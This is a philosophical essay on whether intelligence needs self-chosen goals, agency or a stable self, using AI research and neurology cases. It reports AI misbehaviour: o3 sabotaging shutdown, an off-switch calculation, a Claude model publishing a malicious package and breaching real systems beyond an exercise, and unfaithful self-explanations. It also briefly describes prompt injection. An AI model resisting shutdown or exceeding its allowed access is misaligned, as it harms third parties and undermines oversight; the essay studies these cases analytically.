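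Suppose a general orders two officers to take the same bridge by dawn. One sends his troops straight at the guns. The other notices that the river is low and leads hers across upstream in the dark. She has handled the problem more intelligently, but both officers got their goal from the general, so the origin of the goal can't explain the difference.

Choosing goals can itself take intelligence, as when a mathematician finds a question that opens up a new field. Her intelligence shows in her judgment about where the question would lead, and that judgment can also serve an assigned goal, as when an employer asks someone to look for good questions. A device that picked its goals by rolling dice would need nobody to assign them, but that wouldn't make it more intelligent. *AI Narrative Breakdown* makes a similar point about ChatGPT, whose answers vary because its developers built in some randomness,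 not because it has a will of its own.

### Does a goal depend on who is looking?

In 2016 Sutton had taken a more relaxed view of goals. He wrote that having a goal is a relationship between a system and an observer, not really a property of the system. A system has a goal for a given observer if it is more useful for that observer to understand it through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. A homeowner does best to think of a thermostat as something that keeps the temperature steady, but it has no goal for someone repairing it, who needs to know about its parts. A weak player can best understand a chess program as trying to checkmate her, while the person who wrote a simple program may predict it better by thinking about the code. Sutton took this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who calls such a way of understanding a system a "stance".

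The 2016 definition fits badly with Sutton's flat statement in 2025 that language models have no goals. Nobody can predict what a large model will do by tracing the calculations through its billions of weights, but people can often predict what an AI agent will do by assuming it will keep changing the program until the tests pass. By that definition, the agent therefore has a goal for almost everyone, including the people who built it.

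The definition also has the odd consequence that a chess program could lose its goal, and with it its intelligence, because its opponent had read the code. Sutton seems willing to accept this, since he says there is no absolute test of "true intelligence" and that there shouldn't be one. But his notes from 2001 contain a test that depends less on the observer, in William James's comparison of an air bubble with a frog. A bubble rising through water stays stuck under an upturned jar, but a frog that gets stuck keeps trying until it finds a way round. One can block a system's usual route and see whether it finds another, and the result will be the same whether or not the observer knows how the system works. A thermostat in a house with a broken boiler keeps sending the same signal, while an AI agent that can't install one piece of software will often look for a substitute.

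### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, think that being an agent takes more than this. They use three conditions from earlier work by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues:

- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so marks itself off from its surroundings.
- Normativity: its own way of existing determines what is good or bad for it.
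- Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of what it does, and adjusts its dealings with its surroundings to suit those norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions, because it makes itself, needs the sugar to do so and controls its own swimming. Barandiaran and Almendros use the example of a patient in a nurse's care to show what the asymmetry condition adds. The care serves the patient's needs, but the patient isn't the one acting. They also allow that agency can arise above the level of metabolism. A person's habits support one another and together form an identity with its own norms, so a philosopher can care about writing a good paper as well as about eating.

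Barandiaran and Almendros, who call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", conclude that language models fail the conditions of individuality and normativity, and only partly meet the condition of interactional asymmetry. People build and maintain the models, and it isn't clear whether "the system" is the text, the network or the hardware. A model's standards of success come from training that people designed, and nothing bad happens to it if it falls short. It also produces output only when prompted. They accept that putting a model in a loop, where it responds to its own earlier output, makes it more of a source of its behaviour. But they still class it as an automaton, which runs without help but doesn't define its own norms.

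One of Barandiaran and Almendros's observations is out of date. They said that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless somebody prompts it to look, and took this as a sign that it lacks norms. Patel pointed out to Sutton that models working on a mathematical problem now stop partway, reject their approach and start again. Barandiaran and Almendros can still say that the standards behind such corrections came from human writing and from training, but that doesn't make the corrections any less useful.

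Barandiaran and Almendros's verdict is about agency, and it shows that language models are not intelligent only if intelligence requires being an agent of this kind. Their statement that minds arose in nature through the evolution of agency, and not through playing chess, is only a causal claim about how animals came to have minds. They also use the word "task" for something that a machine can carry out as a mere operation and a person can carry out as an action. If finding a proof is a task in this sense, we can ask how well a system does it without settling whether the system is acting.

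### Agency without intelligence

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than people apply to human beings. Looser conditions can lead to the opposite of Barandiaran and Almendros's verdict. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) argues that AI has separated the ability to act successfully from any need to understand or be intelligent. He and J. W. Sanders had earlier proposed three features that make something an agent, which *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) lists as interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. A sea wave changes the beach but can't learn to do so better, whereas ChatGPT's behaviour improves through reinforcement learning.

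Luciano Floridi argued that language models lack intelligence because they work on the form of a text, not its meaning, and because they made silly mistakes. In January 2023, for example, ChatGPT couldn't name the only daughter of Laura's mother. Mistakes that old are weak evidence about current models, so his case depends on the claim about meaning. Whether agency can exist without intelligence, as he holds, also depends on how one defines intelligence. By McCarthy's definition, a system that achieves goals and learns to achieve them better already has some intelligence, so the kind of agency Floridi describes could not exist without it.

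Chen and colleagues argue that a system can be intelligent without goals of its own. In a passage quoted on Daily Nous, they concede that language models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents usually start work only when a user gives them a task. But they compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when people came to ask, and they think we should call it intelligent if its answers were reliably correct. According to Johnson, they also hold that AI systems do not become more intelligent by becoming more autonomous.

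Conner complained that the comparison with the oracle needs more argument, and a surgeon's training provides some. When a hospital first lets a trainee operate without supervision, it shows trust in her skill but doesn't add to it. She may well improve faster over the following year, because she makes more decisions and sees how they turn out. Similarly, an AI agent that can run experiments all night has more chances to find and fix its mistakes than one that must wait for approval at every step. Working unsupervised can therefore help a system achieve more, and sometimes learn more, but it is at most a practical requirement for intelligence.

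However, the oracle still has a goal, because whoever asks it a question gives it one. To answer a hard question, it may have to set itself several more.

### Great ability without a will

If intelligence doesn't require self-chosen goals, people might be able to build extremely capable AI that wants nothing. Eric Drexler draws this conclusion in AI Prospects. He complains that many writers on AI safety assume that advanced systems will be beings that modify themselves, and then warn about what those beings might do. In his view, even superintelligent AI can be a set of resources that people manage, so the main question is how people should use it. Similarly, he describes "self-improvement" as many separate AI research tasks, which machines can increasingly do without any machine setting out to improve itself.

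In February 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a more specific proposal, called Scientist AI. One part of the system would develop theories to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. The system would be designed to understand the world, not to change it. People could use it for research and to supervise AI agents. Before an agent took a step, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the step would cause harm, and other software would block the step if the chance was too high.

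The standard reply is that a system can be dangerous without a will of its own, because an assigned goal is enough. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, unless its designers took special precautions, because it can't win games while it is off. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed things that would help with almost any final goal, including staying in existence, keeping the same goal, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. On this account, the robot would protect itself only as a means to its goal, so it needn't fear death or value its life.

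An AI agent may be more likely to achieve its goal if it disables its off switch, depending on how likely a shutdown is. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task if nobody interferes, but there is a 30% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. If it could disable the switch, but the effort would lower its chance of finishing to 85%, it would still do better to disable it. If the chance of a shutdown were only 1%, it would do better to leave the switch alone, since 0.99 × 0.9 is about 89%. This assumes that the agent can foresee the shutdown, can do something about it, and has a goal that only finishing the task would satisfy. If its instructions treated an orderly shutdown as no worse than success, it would gain nothing by resisting.

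Experiments on current models suggest that the wording of a goal matters in this way. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, even though its instructions said to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then repeated the experiment with clearer instructions, which said that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the sabotage stopped. The models had probably been trying to finish their work rather than to survive. This is reassuring about their motives, but Omohundro's argument also predicts it, because his robot resists being switched off so that it can keep pursuing the game.

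Bengio takes this reply into account in his proposal. A system that only estimates probabilities isn't pursuing anything in the world that a shutdown would interrupt. But other people could make it part of an agent by asking it which action would most likely achieve some goal, carrying out that action, reporting the result and asking again. The combined system would have a goal even though the question-answering part had none, so the safety of Scientist AI depends on what people connect it to. Drexler expected the value of powerful agents to be "surprisingly small", but AI companies have since worked hard to sell them.

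### How far an assigned goal can lead

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four cybersecurity incidents shows what a capable model may do with a goal set by someone else. An outside company had built exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but the company's setup error gave them access. In an earlier report on three of the incidents, Anthropic noted that the exercises left the choice of method open.

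One model, Claude Mythos 5, read that a user at the target regularly tried to install a software package that did not yet exist on PyPI, a public package library. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name, which required a PyPI account. The account required an email address, and the email address required a phone number, so the model looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to get into a real company's database. The model took nearly 1,900 actions in the session.

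The model passes James's test for having a goal, since it kept finding new ways round whatever blocked it. Its behavior also supports part of Bostrom's list. Nobody told Claude to acquire accounts or money, and it sought them because they would help with the exercise. But Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. These are the company's own findings, and they depend partly on the models' written reasoning, which may not fully record why they acted. METR, an independent research group, is also investigating.

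Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. It did not excuse the models on the grounds that they were following instructions. To find out what would have stopped Mythos 5, researchers replayed parts of the session with changes. When they inserted a reminder to deal only with the systems named in the task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier. The model's own recent actions seem to have made it more likely to continue.

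Another replay tested whether a model would give up its goal if it had permission. It used a separate incident, in which an unreleased Claude model went looking for its target after the target machine shut down and ended up breaking into other organisations' systems. The researchers added an instruction that the model could end the exercise without penalty if the equipment had failed. It quit every time when they restarted it from the moment it found the target missing, and in 40% of runs when they restarted it from a later point, where it was already debating whether the internet around it was real. A system that valued its own continuation, or the goal for its own sake, would have had little reason to accept the offer so readily. This gives some support to Drexler's view that great ability needn't come with a will, although the same model, without permission to stop, had attacked real organisations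 in pursuit of a goal it had been given.

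## Whether intelligence needs a stable self

A person who dropped a goal as readily as that Claude model did, over one added instruction, might seem to have no settled self, and one could conclude that there was nobody there to be intelligent. Whether that follows depends on what a self is. People use the word for at least five things:

- functional unity, which means that information in one part of a system is available to the other parts at the same time
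- persistence through memory, so that later stages of the system retain what happened to earlier ones
- a model of oneself, meaning that the system represents its own abilities, condition or history
- a consistent character, so that it behaves in a recognisable way from one situation to the next
- a boundary between the system and the rest of the world.

A person can lose some features of a stable self and keep others. A man who is very drunk may act out of character, overestimate his abilities and remember nothing the next day, but he still has one body and can hold a conversation.

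### One thinker for all the premises

Suppose a nurse knows that Mrs Hall is allergic to penicillin, and a pharmacist down the corridor knows that her new tablets contain it. Neither can conclude that the tablets are dangerous for her until one of them tells the other. The best argument that intelligence needs a self generalises from cases like this:

1. To draw a conclusion from several premises, one thinker must hold all the premises together.
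2. Intelligence includes drawing conclusions.
3. So intelligence needs a single thinker, or self.

The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who wrote that "the 'I think' must be able to accompany all my representations." Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, explains that Kant meant a standpoint from which someone can treat different experiences as evidence for or against a claim. For example, you see a dark sky, people hurrying and a food truck's window coming down, and you judge that the truck has closed. A cat that hears a tin opener expects food, but Rousse thinks it can't ask whether that inference is good.

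The first premise seems right, but it requires the information to be together only long enough to draw the conclusion. Kant himself recognized this in a footnote to the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), where he imagined a row of elastic balls, each of which hits the next and passes on all its motion. If thinking things could pass on their thoughts in the same way, the last in the row would have all the earlier thoughts as its own, even though no single thing had lasted throughout. He concluded that the unity of thought does not prove that we have a lasting soul. Long proofs often build on earlier results in a similar way. A mathematician can prove a minor result on Monday, forget the proof, and use the result on Friday, or a colleague can use it.

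No single component has to hold all the information either, since a swarm of bees can choose the best site even when very few scouts have compared the options. The argument therefore supports functional unity for the length of a task, and it strongly supports the view that this kind of unity is part of what reasoning is.

Rousse sets a stricter requirement. He argues that to be answerable for a belief, you must preserve it over time as a commitment, notice when it conflicts with other commitments or new evidence, revise it because it was mistaken, and explain yourself to other people. He thinks language models clearly fail to meet this requirement. They often abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, and they normally don't carry what they learn in one conversation into the next. But Rousse is describing reflective self-consciousness, which he connects with moral agency. Unless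 intelligence requires that kind of self-consciousness, his account doesn't imply that the models lack intelligence. To solve a problem, you need to remember step 4 long enough to notice if step 12 contradicts it, but you don't need to still remember it a month later.

### Intelligence without new memories

In 1953 a surgeon removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes from a factory worker with severe epilepsy, who became famous as H.M. Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, describe an examination 19 months later. H.M. gave the date as March 1953. He had been talking to another doctor just before he came into the room, and denied that anyone had spoken to him. His memory score was 67, on a scale where 100 is average. Yet his IQ was 112, compared with 104 shortly before the operation, and a long series of tests found nothing wrong with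 his perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. (The operation probably didn't make him cleverer. His seizures had become less disabling, which may have helped.)

One of the other patients, a doctor known as D.C., had the same kind of memory loss and an IQ of 122. He believed he had arrived at the hospital the night before, though he had been there for six weeks. He drew a dog and an elephant for the examiner, and half an hour later did not recognise the drawings as his.

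H.M. also kept his intelligence. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at age 44 and 112 in his early seventies, although it also reports some problems with language. H.M. and D.C. were not isolated cases. *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients* describes seven people with severe memory loss and damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. Their IQs ranged from 99 to 112, and they had no problems in any other area of thinking.

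Both the capacity view and the agent view accept these patients as intelligent, so the ability to retain new experiences can't be part of what intelligence is. The cases don't show that a person could be intelligent without any memory. H.M. still had his vocabulary and his memories of boyhood, and Scoville and Milner found no change in his personality. IQ tests also consist of short problems, and H.M. forgot each task once he turned to a new one. The tests therefore measured what he could do within about the span that the argument from unity of thought requires, and could not have measured how he would manage a year of research.

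Damage to the hippocampus may affect more than memory. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of patient studies, notes that people need the hippocampus to find their way around. In 2007, Demis Hassabis and colleagues asked five amnesic patients to imagine scenes such as lying on a tropical beach, and most produced only disconnected fragments. Someone who can't picture a future scene may find it hard to plan for one, even with a good IQ.

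### Split brains

The two halves of the brain communicate mainly through a thick band of fibres called the corpus callosum. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. Each half mainly controls the opposite hand and processes the opposite side of the visual field, and in most people only the left half can produce speech.

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical result. An experimenter shows a patient the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient says he saw "dog", but when asked to draw with his left hand what he saw, he draws a fire. He never reports a hot dog, because each half of his brain has only one of the words.

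Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga, who began these experiments in the 1960s, took such results to mean that the operation leaves two separate minds in one head. The psychologist Yair Pinto disagrees. The University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) reported that he and his colleagues had found strong evidence of a single conscious perceiver. According to The Psychologist, they ran five experiments with two patients. Whichever side something appeared on, the patients could say where it was or point to it with either hand, but they couldn't compare a picture on the left with one on the right. In Pinto's view, as OUPblog describes it, one agent sees the whole visual field and controls the whole body, but receives two streams of perception that never combine.

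Gazzaniga and his colleagues reply that the halves may be giving each other hints, for example through tiny movements of the eyes or face. In *Split-Brain*, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) describe a case of open hinting. Researchers showed a number to a patient's right hemisphere. His left hemisphere guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until the guess was correct. This could be two minds playing a game, but de Haan and colleagues point out that a single mind might also know the number and have trouble saying it. Their review is a joint statement by researchers from both sides, including Pinto and Lukas Volz, a collaborator of Gazzaniga's. They agreed that there was not enough evidence to show whether a split brain contains one conscious subject or two.

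Bekir and colleagues, who include Gazzaniga and Volz, have since tested four new patients. In one test, an experimenter touched a finger of a blindfolded patient, who had to indicate either the same spot or the matching spot on the other hand. Surgeons had completely cut the corpus callosum of one patient, TJ. She got 26 out of 26 right on the same hand and 4 out of 30 on the other, no better than guessing. Two other patients with complete cuts showed the same pattern. The fourth, BT, still had about a centimetre of the corpus callosum at the back. He got 10 out of 10 on both hands and showed no sign of a split in any test.

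Brain scans support this. Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found that patients with a small remnant kept widespread coordination between the two halves of the brain, while complete cuts disrupted it. BT's operation had also been about six years earlier, so his brain may have reorganised itself around the remaining fibres.

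Bekir and colleagues present their results as evidence against Pinto, and the results do count against his claim that action stays unified after a complete cut, although some patients did only two or three trials of a task. They don't show how many subjects of experience TJ has, because the tests measured what she could do, not what she felt. Pinto hasn't conceded that consciousness is split. In *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), Pinto, Villa and colleagues had already restated his view to say that automatic processes are split but conscious ones are not. *Hemispheric disparity theory* (2026) proposes instead that the unity of the conscious mind is only apparent, even in people with intact brains.

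Intelligence doesn't depend on whether Gazzaniga or Pinto is right. TJ could copy patterns of coloured blocks quickly with her left hand, but with her right hand she couldn't even arrange four blocks in a square. On Gazzaniga's reading, she has one mind that can do the task and another that can't. On Pinto's, she has one mind with badly connected parts. Either way, she reasons well when one half of her brain has what it needs and fails when the two halves have to combine information. The study rates the four patients' intelligence from average to moderately impaired, but it gives no scores from before surgery, so it can't show whether the operation affected their intelligence.

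### Knowing oneself and staying in character

Some self-knowledge is useful. A student who knows she is careless with minus signs will check them. But Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) prove in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* that no finite physical system can represent itself completely. Roughly, any process a system uses to observe something reads a limited number of bits, and describing the process takes more bits than that. Adding a second process to observe the first doesn't help, because the second has the same limitation. If their model of physical systems applies to people, as they intend, people are intelligent without a complete model of themselves.

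A system's partial model of itself can also be wrong without spoiling its work. When Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it found that one set of steps estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the standard method of carrying the one. Its answer was correct even though its explanation didn't match the steps it had used. Self-knowledge seems to be needed in practice, mostly for knowing when to check an answer or ask for help.

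Consistent character is harder to test on patients, because brain damage that changes someone's character often changes other things too. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant, EVR, who had lost part of his frontal lobes in an operation to remove a tumour. His IQ was still superior, but he lost his savings in a business with a disreputable partner, couldn't keep a job, divorced twice, and could spend hours deciding where to have dinner. Measured intelligence evidently survives a big change in character. But someone who struggles this much with everyday decisions has arguably lost some intelligence that the tests don't measure. His trouble may have come from damage to his ability to make decisions rather than from the loss of a settled character.

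### Selves as useful fictions

Some philosophers doubt that people have lasting selves. In 1739, David Hume reported that when he looked for his own self, he found only particular perceptions, such as heat or cold, love or hatred. He concluded that a person is a bundle of perceptions that follow each other very quickly.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a person's continued existence consists in physical and psychological connections, with no further fact about who is who. He imagined surgeons moving the two halves of his brain into the bodies of his two identical brothers. Both people who wake up have his memories and character. They can't both be Parfit, since there are two of them, and nothing makes one a better candidate than the other. He still thought this would be about as good as ordinary survival, because what matters is that somebody later has the right connections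 to him, and two people could have them.

Daniel Dennett compared the self to a centre of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity helps you predict when the chair will tip over, even though it isn't any of the chair's atoms. He thought a self is the main character in the stories that a brain produces, and we use it to make sense of what a body does. He imagined a machine that writes a novel beginning "Call me Gilbert". Nobody would look for Gilbert among the machine's parts. Then he imagined the machine on wheels, telling stories that matched its own adventures, and argued that Gilbert would still be a character in them.

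Gazzaniga's research gives Dennett some support. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* describes his theory that the left hemisphere contains an "Interpreter", which uses language and inference to explain what the person is doing. When TJ failed with the blocks using her right hand, she said something was wrong with her vision. She then did the task easily with her left hand, which suggests her vision was not the problem.

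If Hume, Parfit or Dennett is right, people have always been intelligent without a lasting inner owner of their thoughts, so a machine's lack of one can't show that it isn't intelligent. A defender of the requirement could reply that intelligence needs the memories and stories from which people construct a self. This reply is reasonable, because a construct can be necessary, as money is for a modern economy. But H.M. could add little to his life story after 1953, and he still reasoned well.

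These philosophers give no reason to drop functional unity. Hume admitted in the appendix to *A Treatise of Human Nature* that he could not explain what unites our successive perceptions in thought. A bundle of perceptions that included "Mrs Hall is allergic to penicillin" and "these tablets contain penicillin" could not produce a warning for Mrs Hall unless something connected the two.

### Selves that grow, shrink and divide

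Michael Levin's account keeps the self but does not require it to be stable. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, Levin (2019) defines a self as the set of parts that work together towards particular goals. The self is as large as its cognitive light cone, which is how far those goals reach in space and time. A tick is concerned with its immediate surroundings in the present. A dog remembers a good deal but can't care about what will happen two weeks from now in another town, whereas a person can worry about the death of the Sun.

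A self in this sense has no fixed border. The cells of a healthy body exchange electrical signals and work together to maintain organs that will outlast most of them. In Levin's account of cancer, a cell loses contact with its neighbours and goes back to looking after itself, treating the rest of the body as its surroundings. He thinks the cell is no more selfish than before but now works for a smaller self. He cites experiments in which changing the voltage of certain cells in genetically normal tadpoles made ordinary pigment cells spread like a cancer. Changing the voltage in the opposite direction stopped human cancer genes from producing tumours. These experiments show that communication between cells matters in cancer, but not that "self" is the best word for what the cells lose.

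Selves can also merge, divide and contain one another. An early embryo cut in half can become two normal animals. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, describes flatworms that regrow a whole body from a piece of tail and still show what they learned before losing their heads. He also treats a person's past and future as different selves with different goals, so that someone who locks the fridge at night and hides the key is restraining a later self who cares less about their health.

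Levin still connects selfhood with intelligence. He counts a system as a self if it can pursue goals, have memories that combine several experiences, and receive rewards and punishments, all on a larger scale than its parts can. As in his work with Chis-Ciure, he treats intelligence as skill at navigating a space of possibilities. *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* (Fields and Levin, 2022) includes possible body shapes and patterns of gene activity among such spaces. Something has to do the navigating, so every intelligent system is a self of some size, even if only briefly.

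This makes it easy for a system to count as having a self. Levin treats even a thermostat as a very simple case of pursuing a goal, and he doesn't require a system to be made of a particular material or to have evolved. An AI agent working on an assigned task would therefore have a self for as long as its parts worked towards the goal. The size of a self is also a poor guide to its intelligence. A campaigner who works ineptly for world peace has far bigger goals than a brilliant watchmaker. And a theorem has no location or date, so it isn't clear how large a light cone someone needs to prove one.

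### What would be the self of a language model?

At least four things could count as "the same Claude", and they last for different lengths of time.

| Candidate | What it is | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produced | Until nobody has a copy |
| Running instance | A copy of the model loaded onto processors | Until the operator shuts it down |
| Conversation | The text so far, which the model uses at each step | As long as someone keeps the text |
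| Trained character | The manner and values that post-training encourages | From one conversation to the next, with some variation |

The weights supply the model's general ability, but they don't contain the details of the problem a user has just typed in. A running instance may handle many strangers' conversations at once without passing any information between them, so its work on them doesn't form a single train of thought.

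A conversation is a better candidate. It brings all the premises together, and each new word can depend on any of them. An operator can stop the calculation on one machine and continue it on another without any loss, much as motion passes between Kant's elastic balls. A user can also copy the first half of a conversation and continue it in two different ways, so the kind of division Parfit imagined is now routine. If the first half contained a promising approach to a proof, either branch could finish the proof, so a system can divide without becoming less intelligent.

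A conversation also needs a modest boundary. Suppose an AI agent is summarising a web page that contains a hidden line telling the agent to send its user's files to a stranger. An agent that can't tell its user's instructions from other text may obey. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. To resist it, the agent has to track where each piece of text came from, but it doesn't need a membrane or a permanent border.

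Rousse objects that retraining a model, rolling it back to an earlier version and running many copies at once all disrupt the continuity we expect of a responsible agent. He describes such a system as many dispersed "flickers" rather than one identifiable subject. This description is fair, but each flicker can last long enough to solve a problem.

### Does an unstable character do worse work?

Studies have found a good deal of instability in language models. In 2025 Tommaso Tosato and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to more than 25 models. Changing the order of the questions could shift a model's scores by up to 20%, and even very large models' answers varied noticeably.

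In January 2026 Christina Lu and colleagues identified patterns of activity in three models that corresponded to 275 characters, such as a ghost or a consultant. The patterns differed mainly in how closely each character resembled the usual helpful assistant. The models stayed close to the assistant in conversations about programming, but drifted away from it when users talked about their emotional troubles or asked about the nature of AI. When the researchers limited this drift, harmful answers to manipulative prompts fell by about half, while scores on tests of ability stayed essentially the same. This suggests that a model's ability is largely separate from the stability of its character.

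An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In 2024, Mingqian Zheng and colleagues assigned models 162 roles and asked them factual questions. The roles generally did not improve the models' answers.

Another kind of instability does harm performance. In 2025 Philippe Laban and colleagues took problems that models could solve from a single message and spread the details over several messages. Average performance fell by 39%, but most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put the same pieces into one message. This is close to a direct test of the argument from unity of thought, since the models did much worse when the premises arrived separately. However, the drop happened because the models tended to attempt an answer too early and then rely on it, not because they failed to persist. They would have done better by relying less on what they had already said.

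Changing an answer too easily is also a problem. In the 2025 study SycEval, Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged models' answers to questions about mathematics and medicine. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15% of cases, as Rousse would expect, and from a wrong answer to a right one in about 44%. These models are now old, and the exact rates will have changed. In both studies, a model does better by changing its mind when it has a good reason to, which is different from having the same personality from day to day.

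### Projects, promises and trust

Most of this evidence concerns tasks that take minutes or hours. Someone who thinks intelligence requires a stable self can reply that people most value the intelligence used in projects that take years, such as raising a child or building a company, and that these projects need someone who remembers the plan and sticks to it.

A shopkeeper who forgets her decisions will do badly however well she reasons about each sale. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2025, when it let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. An employee questioned giving staff discounts when nearly all the customers were staff. The model said it would end the discounts, but was offering them again within days. It also lost track of what it was, claiming to have signed a contract in person at the address of the family in *The Simpsons* and promising to deliver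 orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The shop lost money, mainly because of poor pricing rather than this confusion.

Even a long project may need a lasting plan rather than a lasting planner. Builders began Cologne Cathedral in 1248, stopped in the sixteenth century, resumed in 1842 and finished in 1880. No builder lived to see more than a small part of the work, but later builders could work partly from a medieval drawing of the front, half of which had been found in 1814. When Anthropic gave its AI shopkeeper a newer model, better records and stricter procedures, the business improved. The newer model probably accounts for some of the improvement, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of the records. Long projects do require some kind of persistence in practice, but external records can provide part of it.

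Promises and trust require more, because a customer who is promised a refund by one copy of a model wants the next copy to honour it. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. Moffatt needed someone who would still be there later and could be held to the promise, and a company could do this. Users also need to predict how a model will treat them, so its character needs to be reasonably consistent. An erratic model may still be brilliant, as an erratic surgeon may be, but people would be wise to choose a more consistent one.
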